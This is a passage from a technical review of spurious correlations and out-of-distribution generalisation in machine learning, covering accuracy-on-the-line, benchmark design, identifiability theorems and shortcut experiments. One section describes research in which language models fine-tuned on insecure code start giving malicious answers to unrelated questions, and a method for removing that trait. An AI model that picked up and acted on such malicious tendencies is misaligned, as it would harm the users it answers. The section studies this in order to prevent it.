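| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line relating ordinary to shifted test accuracy, but not off it. Results on ImageNet-V2 also followed a nearly perfect upward line, even though Ye and colleagues measured some change in the correlation between bias and label in that dataset.

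Theory had not predicted such regularity. The classical guarantee is only that a model's accuracies on the two distributions differ by no more than the distance between those distributions. In the frog and bird example, with 95% typical backgrounds in training and 50% at test, the total variation distance is 0.45. A model with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test could therefore score anything from 50% upwards on the new photographs, and the background rule scores exactly 50%.

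Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

### When the line should slope down

A small calculation shows what decides the direction. Suppose a model goes by the background on a share t of the photographs and by the animal on the rest, and that it recognises animals with accuracy s. If the background is typical in a share ρ of the training photographs and ρ′ of the test photographs, then

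in-distribution accuracy = t·ρ + (1 − t)·s,

accuracy after the shift = t·ρ′ + (1 − t)·s.

The pairs below show accuracy before and after the shift for three imaginary collections of models, with ρ = 0.95 and ρ′ = 0.50.

| How the models differ | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0, 0.5, 1, with s = 90% | 90 / 90 | 92.5 / 70 | 95 / 50 | falls |
| t = 0, 0.5, 1, with s = 99% | 99 / 99 | 97 / 74.5 | 95 / 50 | rises |
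| s = 80%, 90%, 99%, with t = 0.5 | 87.5 / 65 | 92.5 / 70 | 97 / 74.5 | rises |

If the models differ only in how much they use the background, the line falls when s lies between ρ′ and ρ, because the background is then more reliable than the model's own recognition of animals during training but less reliable at test. If the models differ only in how well they recognise animals, the line rises, even though every model in the last row uses the background for half its answers. Models can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut and still produce a rising line, and whether the line rises or falls depends partly on which models the researchers trained.

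### Inverse relations in real data

Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported finding no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a large 2022 study. Teney, Oh and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) that such studies had sampled too narrow a range of models.

Their main experiment returned to Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They produced another 24,000 by training 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with a penalty when two copies responded to the same features, which pushed the copies towards different cues.

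Among the ordinary models built on one pretrained network, accuracy at the new hospital mostly fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, though the in-distribution differences were small. The pattern was much clearer among the varied models, which showed both a rising and a falling trend, as if accuracy at the new hospital peaked and further gains on the training hospitals then reduced it.

Teney and colleagues then tested their explanation for why others had missed this. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The plot showed a vertical band instead of the falling trends, matching the pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Differences between the pretrained networks were large enough to hide the trade-off within each one.

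The varied models came from a procedure designed to produce unusual solutions, so they are better evidence that a trade-off is possible than that developers will commonly meet it. Experiments with standard training methods partly address this objection. In four of five more datasets, Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to different extents, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after the shift. One of the four was Waterbirds, a cross-bias test in which land birds and water birds appear on land or water backgrounds. Within single training runs, the two accuracies often peaked at different passes through the data, so a developer who stopped training at the highest validation score would often have missed the model that did best after the shift.

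### Memorised label noise

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the line can slope downward when some training labels are wrong and the models interpolate, which means they are trained until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

In an experiment on Colored MNIST, networks had to decide whether a digit was below five, with colour as the bias. The researchers flipped a share of the labels, trained each network to zero training error, and tested it on clean labels with a weaker link between colour and label. When few labels were flipped, networks with higher ordinary test accuracy also did better on this shifted test, but when more were flipped, they did worse.

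They repeated the experiment on satellite images of 30 kinds of object, using a version of the dataset in which the kind of object is linked to the region of the world. With more than 400 trained models, they could separate the two factors.

| Label noise | Model fits every training label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | positive |
| probability 0.5 | yes | negative |
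| probability 0.5 | no | positive, but weaker |

So the spurious correlation alone did not make the line slope downward in these experiments. It did appear to be necessary, because in further tests noise without it did not make the line slope downward either.

Their proof concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Some features carry the signal and the rest are irrelevant, and the shift alters only the irrelevant ones. Let k be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier nevertheless uses. The theorem has three conditions:

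- The weights on these k features have sizes between τ and M, so none is negligible.
- On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift pushes these features against the classifier's weights by at least γ.
- No example in the positive class has a score above τγk, so the combined push can overcome it.

If C is the highest such score and σ bounds the random spread of the shift in each feature, the shift turns a positive example into a negative one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

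Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, if τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the guaranteed error rate on these examples is 12% with 25 irrelevant features, 89% with 50, and above 99.9% with 100. Label noise matters because a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant features that distinguish that example from similar ones. Larger training sets contain more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

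The shift in the proof moves irrelevant features in a fixed direction, which is closer to a new domain than to a new pairing of familiar cues. So the Colored MNIST experiment is more direct evidence about cross-bias generalisation.

### Do the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts?

The upward line has also shaped opinion about training methods. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods under uniform conditions in a test suite called DomainBed and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best results. This could mean that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025; ICLR 2026), that most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would penalise a model for using a spurious cue.

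They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. A 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the central requirement. The cue's correlation with the label must reverse in the test data, or become weak enough relative to the noise. The frog and bird calculation shows why a small weakening is not enough. If backgrounds are typical in 95% of training photographs and 93% of test photographs, a model that recognises animals with 90% accuracy still loses to the background rule on both. A researcher using that test set would conclude that the background rule was the more robust model. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a training objective that conflicts with accuracy after the shift.)

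When the conditions hold, ordinary test accuracy and accuracy after the shift are not strongly positively correlated across models, so a benchmark that shows such a correlation does not meet the conditions. Colored MNIST passes this check when the link between colour and label reverses at test time. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, ERM scored below chance in that setting.

Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited fail. Follow-up measurements by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, indicate how clearly they fail. Across hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.81 on PACS with sketches as the test set, 0.89 on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, 0.95 on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections,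 and 0.98 on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments.

Results on Camelyon17 differ between studies. Miller and colleagues found widely scattered results, Teney and colleagues found falling trends, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.99 at one test hospital and 0.80 at another. The three groups trained different collections of models. An upward line therefore depends on the set of models as well as the benchmark, as the table of imaginary models suggests, and it cannot by itself prove that a benchmark is unable to reveal shortcuts. The noise-free Colored MNIST models of Sanyal and colleagues also followed an upward line, although the colour cue was weaker in the test data. The argument is more useful as a warning about what a good benchmark score establishes than as a strict test of benchmarks.

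Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis, and a test set from another hospital would not reveal the problem if treated patients were just as common there. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest finding better tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change real-world correlations.

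### Searching for examples on which better models do worse

An upward line for a whole test set could also conceal a downward one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such parts. It works as follows:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the training distribution and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which examples in the new test set each model gets right.
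3. Fix a subset size N and give every test example a selection weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to N.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The procedure does not change the models or their in-distribution scores. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation on held-out models was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate it.

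| Test set | Share selected | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
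| PACS | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The negative correlation persisted on held-out models, whereas it should have vanished if the subsets were coincidences found by searching a large test set. Randomly selected subsets of the same sizes still showed a positive correlation. On the chest X-rays, the negative correlation also persisted when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of architecture, though its strength changed.

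The evidence is weaker for PACS and hospital 5. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but the rank correlation is positive for both of these test sets, which suggests that a minority of models produced the negative correlations. The comparison with the most frequently misclassified examples also doesn't always separate difficulty from spurious correlation. It usually gave correlations near zero for small subsets, but at hospital 5 the 2,500 hardest examples had a rank correlation of −0.74.

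Testing held-out models can't show why better models do worse on a subset. The cause could be wrong test labels rather than spurious cues. If an image of a healthy chest is labelled "Finding", better models will more often be marked wrong on it, and held-out models will repeat the pattern. Comparing the subset with the hardest examples doesn't settle this, because nearly all models get the hardest examples wrong, so there is little variation to correlate. Vision-language models provide some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. They had no training on the task, and their accuracy on the selected examples rose with their accuracy on the original data, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. However, the public datasets may have been in their pretraining data.

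According to the patient records for the chest X-rays, 39% of the selected subset had the label "No Finding", against 38% of the whole set, so a change in label frequencies does not explain the result. One group of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%. The frequency of medical devices also differed, which fits the chest-tube explanation but does not prove it. The other datasets mostly lack such records, and automatic descriptions of the selected images gave inconsistent results.

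The 77% figure is also easy to misread, because a negative correlation gives the direction of the trend on that subset but not its size. The strong model may still be accurate there. For example, if accuracy from a weak model to a strong one rises by 5 points on the whole test set but falls by 2 points on the selected 77%, it must rise by about 28 points on the remaining 23%. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's co-authors, as warning that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That goes further than correlations of −0.3 or −0.46 can support. The results do support the more cautious wording of the published conference abstract, that an upward line *can* be an artefact of averaging over dissimilar examples.

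### Predicting accuracy without test labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the place where a model will run. Several methods try to predict the model's accuracy from such data. One learns a confidence threshold and uses the share of new examples above it as the predicted accuracy. Another measures how often different models agree, because on many datasets the relationship between agreement on ordinary and shifted data follows a line much like the one for accuracy.

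*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 test sets with 1,444 trained models, checking whether the predictions ranked the models correctly. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur or noise, which earlier studies had mostly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts. The benchmark includes three datasets known for strong spurious correlations (Waterbirds, the CelebA faces and the CheXpert X-rays), and for these the test set is the group on which models do worst. The CelebA test set has only 180 images, so a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 4 points, and any ranking of the 30 models tested on it is imprecise.

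A method that estimates accuracy only from a model's outputs is likely to fail under a pure cross-bias shift. The background rule's answers and confidence depend only on the background, so if swamps and skies are as common at test as they were in training, the overall distribution of its outputs is the same in both. The method must therefore predict the same 95% accuracy at test as in training, even when the true figure has fallen to 50%.

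Comparing models helps only if they use different cues. Two models that classify by background alone will agree on every photograph, however the animals and backgrounds are paired. A background model and a perfect animal recogniser would agree on 95% of the training photographs, but on only 50% of photographs in which animals and backgrounds are evenly mixed. This drop in agreement would alert developers to a change, but they would still need labels to find out which model is right.

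### When ordinary accuracy is a usable guide

Ordinary accuracy is most useful for choosing between models that differ mainly in general ability, such as larger and smaller versions of one network, when the new data come from a process much like the old one. Miller and colleagues provide good evidence for this case, having found a nearly perfect linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original datasets and on reproduced ones. Ordinary accuracy is also a reasonable guide when the signal predicts the training labels better than the bias does and the models can learn the signal well, because relying on the bias then lowers accuracy even before the shift.

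In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide for choices that affect which cue a model uses. These include when to stop training, as the Waterbirds results show, and whether to use ERM or a method designed to suppress a bias. A method that succeeds in suppressing the bias may lower in-distribution accuracy because it gives up a cue that helps on the training distribution. Noisy labels are another reason for caution, especially if the model has fitted all of them.

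Even if models with better ordinary test accuracy do better on one new test set, they may not do better on another. To examine this in language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of ordinary test accuracy before correlating results across test sets. Otherwise, results on two test sets could correlate merely because stronger models do better on both.

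## Can a model learn the intended task from biased data alone?

The previous sections covered how to choose between trained models. This section is about producing the right model in the first place, which no training procedure can do reliably when the training set contains only aligned examples. A procedure may still find the intended rule, but only if its built-in preferences happen to match what the developer wanted.

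### One training set, two tasks

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the argument with images that vary in colour and shape, where each cue has L possible values. Let X(i, j) be an image with colour i and shape j. Its correct label is i if the task is to name the colour and j if the task is to name the shape. A diagonal training set contains only the images in which i and j are equal, X(1, 1) to X(L, L), so the two tasks produce identical training data.

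A training procedure that receives only these data must return the same model whichever task the developer has in mind, or, if it uses random seeds, the same models with the same probabilities. Scimeca and colleagues prove that if each cue has L possible values, a model with perfect accuracy on one cue, measured over all combinations, scores exactly 1/L on any other. In their experiments with L = 3, two of the three types of network scored nearly 100% on one cue and about 33% on the rest.

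A short derivation extends the result to models that mix the cues. There are L² combinations of colour and shape. On each of the L diagonal ones, a single answer can be right for both tasks, which adds at most 2 to the combined score. On each of the L² − L others, an answer can match the colour or the shape but not both, which adds at most 1. Dividing by the number of combinations gives

colour accuracy + shape accuracy ≤ [2L + (L² − L)] / L² = 1 + 1/L.

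The two accuracies sum to at most 1 + 1/L, so no procedure can guarantee more than (1 + 1/L)/2 on both tasks. This bound is 75% for L = 2, 67% for L = 3 and 55% for L = 10. A model that chooses between colour and shape with equal probability on every conflicting image reaches it exactly. With three perfectly aligned cues, the same argument gives a bound of 63% for L = 3 and 43% for L = 10. More aligned images or a larger network would not raise these bounds.

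The bound limits what a procedure can guarantee, but a particular model can do much better on one task. A network that always uses shape rather than colour would score 100% if shape were the signal and 1/L if colour were. This tendency, called an inductive bias, is a form of extra information, though the developer may not know it is there. Mucsányi and colleagues complain that conference papers often claim to have solved cross-bias generalisation from a diagonal training set, usually with the help of an unstated ingredient.

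### Do conflicting examples settle the matter?

Real training sets are seldom perfectly diagonal. The 1,000 frog and bird photographs included 50 with the "wrong" background, so a rule based on the animal gets all 1,000 right and a rule based on the background gets 950. If the developer can assume that the intended cue always gives the correct label, they can in principle use these 50 photographs to identify that cue.

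That assumption often fails, because annotators make mistakes and some images are ambiguous. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show the consequences in *ZIN*, using an example with two labels and data from two sources of equal size. The table gives the share of examples in which each cue agrees with the label, under two accounts of how the data arose.

| Account | Cue | Source 1 | Source 2 | Merged |
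|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape determines the label, with some noise | shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B: colour determines the label, with some noise | shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under account A the stable cue is shape, and under account B it is colour. But once the sources are merged, every combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability under both accounts. For example, both cues agree with the label in 63.75% of cases under either account. A developer who has only the merged data cannot tell which account is true, even with unlimited examples, including many where the cues conflict. If the examples are tagged by source, the developer can easily tell.

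Lin and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of inputs and labels that mixes several sources, another process would generate the same distribution but have different stable cues. They also tested the example with images. Colored MNIST follows account A, and a counterpart they built, MCOLOR, follows account B. In both test sets, the spurious cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Source tags | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
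|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the stable cue only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL is a method that infers the sources itself. It trains an ordinary model, splits the data into two artificial sources on which that model's reliability differs as much as possible, and then looks for cues that are equally reliable in both. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) includes a proof that if the first model predicts from the bias alone, the best split separates aligned from conflicting examples. This is the split EIIL needs on Colored MNIST, where colour is both the stronger cue and the bias. On MCOLOR, colour is again the stronger cue, but it is now the signal, and EIIL discards it. EIIL assumes that the bias is the cue an ordinary model picks up first. Testing it only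 on Colored MNIST could hide this assumption and suggest that it needs no information about the bias.

In the example, the strength of a cue's association with the label can't reveal the bias, because colour is the stronger cue under both accounts. *FiLoRA* (2026), which presents a method for controlling the features a model uses, reports the same difficulty when ranking features by mutual information, a measure of how much information a feature gives about the label. Several features near the top were mostly spurious. The classes were about as easy to separate after removing the spurious features as after removing the genuine ones.

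*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes an even more symmetrical case, for graph data. When the sources are merged, the stable part and the spurious part have exactly the same relation to the label, so swapping them changes nothing in the training data. Two methods that try to infer the sources did worse than ERM.

### When source tags help

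Tags identify the signal only under certain conditions. Lin and colleagues study a more general kind of side information, a variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, uses Z to divide the examples into groups and penalises cues whose relation to the label varies between groups. Write H(Y | S) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once S is known. For ZIN to find the signal, two conditions must hold:

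- For every grouping g based on Z, H(Y | S, g) = H(Y | S). Once S is known, the grouping reveals nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious cue B, some grouping g makes H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, g) greater than a positive constant. In other words, B has to predict the label differently in different groups.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN fails if either of these conditions is violated. They also prove that the conditions are sufficient, assuming that the model is flexible enough to fit the data, that every cue carries some information the others lack, and that combining a spurious cue with another cue does not hide its instability. The proofs cover choosing among given cues and linear combinations of them, but not a deep network that has to extract the cues from pixels.

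The conditions also explain why domain labels can be useless. Suppose a developer tags every photograph in a diagonal dataset as "swamp" or "sky". All the frogs are tagged "swamp" and all the birds "sky", so the tags repeat the class labels. Mucsányi and colleagues give this as a reason why domain generalisation methods do not solve the diagonal case. Other tags, such as the photographer's name, would not help either, because background predicts the label perfectly in the whole dataset. H(Y | B) is already 0, and no grouping can lower it. Tags are useful only if the correlation strength differs between sources, as with the 80% and 90% in account A.

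Experiments with ZIN roughly fit the theory. One task was to predict whether a celebrity is smiling, in photographs where smiling correlates with gender. Instead of the gender labels, ZIN used other recorded attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses. With one attribute, its accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM, which used the gender labels. In another task, classifying land cover from satellite data, grouping by location gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent and grouping by climate gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues say grouping by climate did worse because climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

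Later theorems still need assumptions, but different ones. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method can learn stable cues without source tags or recorded side information if the data meet certain conditions. The method forms its groups from input attributes that are independent of the label. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the conditions on the data supply the information that the tags would have supplied.

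In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified setting in which all variables are Gaussian and related linearly. The input has d dimensions, of which k carry the signal and the rest are spurious. If the link between the spurious dimensions and the label is the same in every source, no amount of data can identify the signal. If the link varies in enough independent directions, the signal is identifiable except in degenerate cases, but this guarantee requires at least d − k + 1 sources, or eleven sources for ten spurious dimensions. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

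Under stronger assumptions, they also find that the number of examples needed per source is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where m is the number of sources and γ measures how much the spurious link varies between them. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. So a developer with many similar sources may gain more from adding one where the spurious link is different than from collecting more data from the existing ones.

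Even when the data contain enough information to identify the signal, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the signal from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can if a certain related problem is as hard as they assume. They do not claim that this assumption follows from established results.

The experiments on real images are weaker evidence that diversity helps. For IRM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting, but it also rose from 68% to 84% for ERM, which doesn't use source tags. The high-diversity setting had a weaker overall bias, which probably explains much of the gain.

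### What information a developer can add

Mucsányi and colleagues sort cross-bias problems by what the developer has besides aligned examples. The table follows their scheme and also lists the assumptions the developer must still make.

| Extra information | What the developer can do with it | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that works for every task | The model's own preference happens to be right |
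| Conflicting training examples with bias labels | Give these examples more weight | The labelled cue is the one the model relies on |
| Conflicting training examples without bias labels | Try to detect them, then give them more weight | Some sign distinguishes them, such as early errors |
| Prior knowledge of the type of bias | Train a deliberately biased model and make the main model differ from it | The developer has guessed the bias correctly |
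| A few labelled test examples | Train several models that use different cues and keep the best | At least one of them uses the signal |
| A few unlabelled test examples | Find where the candidate models disagree | Something else shows which model is right |

Bias labels help only if they describe the right cue. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which cats, dogs and people usually appear together and the task is to detect cats. Giving more weight to a conflicting example, such as a picture of a cat and a dog without a person, helps if the model relies on people but makes the bias worse if it relies on dogs.

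A developer can choose between models using only a few labelled test examples. In an evenly mixed test set with two animals and two backgrounds, half the photographs are conflicting, so five random photographs include at least one conflicting one 97% of the time. One correct label on a conflicting photograph distinguishes a model that uses only the background from one that identifies the animal perfectly. If the labels are noisy or the models mix cues, the developer needs more examples.

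Unlabelled test examples are much less useful. An evenly mixed set of coloured shapes contains the same images whether the task is colour or shape, so the bound of (1 + 1/L)/2 still applies to a procedure that has access to all of them. Unlabelled examples could help if the developer knew something else, for example that nine tenths of the test animals are frogs while only half the backgrounds are swamps. Mucsányi and colleagues list the use of unlabelled test examples as feasible, but say they are not convinced that continuing to train the model on them, which is one version of this approach, can work in general.

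Training many models that disagree with one another doesn't remove the difficulty. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves that for a test set of n examples with two labels, there can be 2n − 1 models of which no two agree on more than half the examples and none is more accurate than chance (50%). With 100 test images, that would be 199 models. This is a worst case, and real networks tend to find rules based on recognisable cues, but that tendency is again an inductive bias.

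### How information leaks in

When a method succeeds without any declared extra information, it has usually received that information in an undeclared way. Mucsányi and colleagues compare model development to a closed physical system, in which nothing new should appear unless someone adds it. They list several ways that knowledge of the test distribution can leak into development. Researchers may tune settings on test examples, look at test images before making design choices, or adjust a method until its score on a public benchmark improves.

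How a method's settings are chosen can affect accuracy more than which method is used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several ways of choosing them. On Colored MNIST, when they chose by validation accuracy on the training sources, ERM averaged 52.0% on the test sources and IRM 51.8%. When they chose by accuracy on data from the test source, ERM rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. IRM therefore did better than ERM only when the settings were chosen using data from the test source.

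Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test source, one for each combination of settings. Picking the best of 20 options conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, but choosing between colour and shape takes only one bit. A single fact can turn a cross-bias problem from impossible to easy, so such problems are unusually sensitive to small leaks from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating the rule for choosing settings as part of the algorithm, and regard an algorithm without one as incomplete.

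Mucsányi and colleagues give an example from the paper that introduced RSC, one of the methods Ye and colleagues compared. RSC's developers tried several ways of suppressing features on PACS and kept the one with the highest average accuracy on the held-out image styles, 82.9% against 79.9% for the baseline. But the held-out styles were supposed to represent data that nobody had examined, so part of the gain may be specific to PACS.

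Validation sets with group labels are a less obvious source of information about the bias. Lin and colleagues mention a method by Liu and co-authors that gives more weight to examples an ordinary model gets badly wrong. The method needs no group labels for training, but it is tuned on a small validation set that has them, so someone must already have identified the bias and labelled it. This saves labelling effort, since a validation set is much smaller than a training set, but it doesn't show that a developer could manage without knowing the bias.

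A model fine-tuned on a diagonal dataset has also learned from its pretraining data. If that data included millions of photographs of frogs in all sorts of places, the model has not learned from biased data alone. Mucsányi and colleagues add that this need not matter in practice. A face recogniser trained on every person in the world would never have to generalise to a stranger, and its users would be satisfied. The pretraining data does matter when someone credits the result to the fine-tuning method.

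### A claim of success "without supervision"

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this reasoning. The paper is about language models that pick up an unwanted trait along with a task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, because its training set is diagonal, meaning that every example combines the coding task with the manner of someone hiding bad intentions.

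The method first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction in the resulting change to each group of weights. It then repeats the fine-tuning from the start while blocking changes along those directions, so nobody has to label the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, the malicious answers disappeared, and the model performed 98% as well on the task as after ordinary fine-tuning. In a second experiment, with bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell to about a fifth.

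The impossibility argument still holds, because the method relies on three assumptions. The trait must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be complex, so that its push spreads over many directions. And the trait must be improbable under the pretrained model, so that it pushes the weights much more than the task does. The last assumption brings in outside information, since the model learned from its pretraining data that writing code and hiding malice do not normally go together.

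The theorem's guarantee weakens as the trait's push gets smaller relative to the task's. Let R be the size of the trait's push divided by that of the task's, and r the number of directions over which the task's push is evenly spread. Apart from sampling error, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least 1 − 2/(R√r), where 1 is a perfect match. For R = 4 and r = 4 this is 0.75, but for R = 1 and r = 4 it is 0, which guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this a strength because, they say, the method then correctly identifies no spurious factor. However, the algorithm always finds a strongest direction and blocks it, whether it belongs to the trait or the task. They advise inspecting the directions and making "a domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them, and this judgement is a form of supervision.

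### Who decides which cue is the bias?

A person has to identify the bias because it can't be identified from the data alone, and in fairness cases this choice is a moral or legal one. For example, a bank predicting whether borrowers will default can legitimately use loan size, income and repayment history, but not gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Mucsányi and colleagues, who give this example, base the distinction on a principle of equal opportunity, by which people who are alike in the respects relevant to the task should be treated the same.

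The reason for excluding a cue here is different from the one in the frog example. Gender might keep predicting defaults for as long as the bank operates, and the bank would still have to ignore it. Accuracy on new data, even from a different distribution, can't show whether using such a cue is acceptable.

Where no such objection applies, discarding the bias can waste information. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue for using it. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cow or a camel, a person would look at the background, and grass makes a cow more likely. The argument holds only if the background provides information about the label beyond what the animal's appearance reveals, which it cannot do when the appearance already determines the label.

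Suppose that, for a given label, the animal's appearance and the background vary independently. Their evidence then combines as

logit p(Y | S, B) = logit p(Y | S) + logit p(Y | B) − logit p(Y),

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Say cows and camels are equally common, the animal's appearance gives a 60% chance of a cow, and 90% of photographs with grass show cows. The combined probability is 93%. But if the model moves to a region where only 10% of grass photographs show cows, the correct figure is 14%, and a model that still uses the old 90% will be confidently wrong. Using the bias safely therefore means estimating its relation to the label again in each new place.

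Stable Feature Boosting, an earlier method by Eastwood and co-authors, does this without new labels. It labels the new photographs with a model that relies only on the animal's appearance, then uses a formula to correct for that model's known error rates. For example, if the model is right for 80% of cows and 80% of camels, and calls 26% of the grass photographs cows, the true share of cows in those photographs is (0.26 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 10%. The correction fails if the error rates change in the new place. It also becomes unstable when the appearance model is weak, which is when the bias would be most valuable. At 55% accuracy for each animal, the denominator is only 0.1, which magnifies any error in the observed share tenfold.

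Li and colleagues extend the approach to cases where the label frequencies change too, and use the background to estimate which training source a new photograph most resembles. Their method needs several tagged sources to separate signal from bias, so it does not resolve the ambiguity of a diagonal dataset. Their theory requires at least one more source than the bias has dimensions, and each source must change the bias in a sufficiently different way.

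On PACS their method averaged 83.4%, against 81.5% for the best competitor and 78.0% for ERM. On two larger benchmarks, it led the best competitor by only 0.3 points (Office-Home) and 0.2 points (DomainNet). PACS contains little correlation shift, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform if a familiar background became associated with a different class. PACS also provides only three training sources at a time, which satisfies the theory only if the bias has at most two dimensions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice, and recommend testing whether the learned signal and bias features are independent before relying on them.

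## When several cues predict the label, which one does a neural network learn?

When a training set is diagonal, the network's inductive bias determines which cue it learns. In experiments, networks of very different designs mostly learn the same cue, often one that a developer would call the bias. A developer therefore can't rely on training several networks and keeping one that learned the signal. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about what would change the cue that networks learn.

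### The card-sorting experiment

Scimeca and colleagues modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. They trained networks on diagonal sets and then tested them on every combination of the cues. For example, if the training images in class 1 are all small, those in class 2 are all triangles and those in class 3 are all blue, a network that puts a small blue triangle in class 3 has used colour to classify it.

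One set of images showed simple shapes on a black background, with colour, scale, shape and orientation as cues, each with three values. The other contained photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as cues, each with two values. Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, and repeated the training of each ten times from different starting parameters.

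On the shapes, colour was by far the dominant cue for all three network types, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. The feedforward network and the transformer used almost nothing else and scored 33.3% on each of the other cues. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

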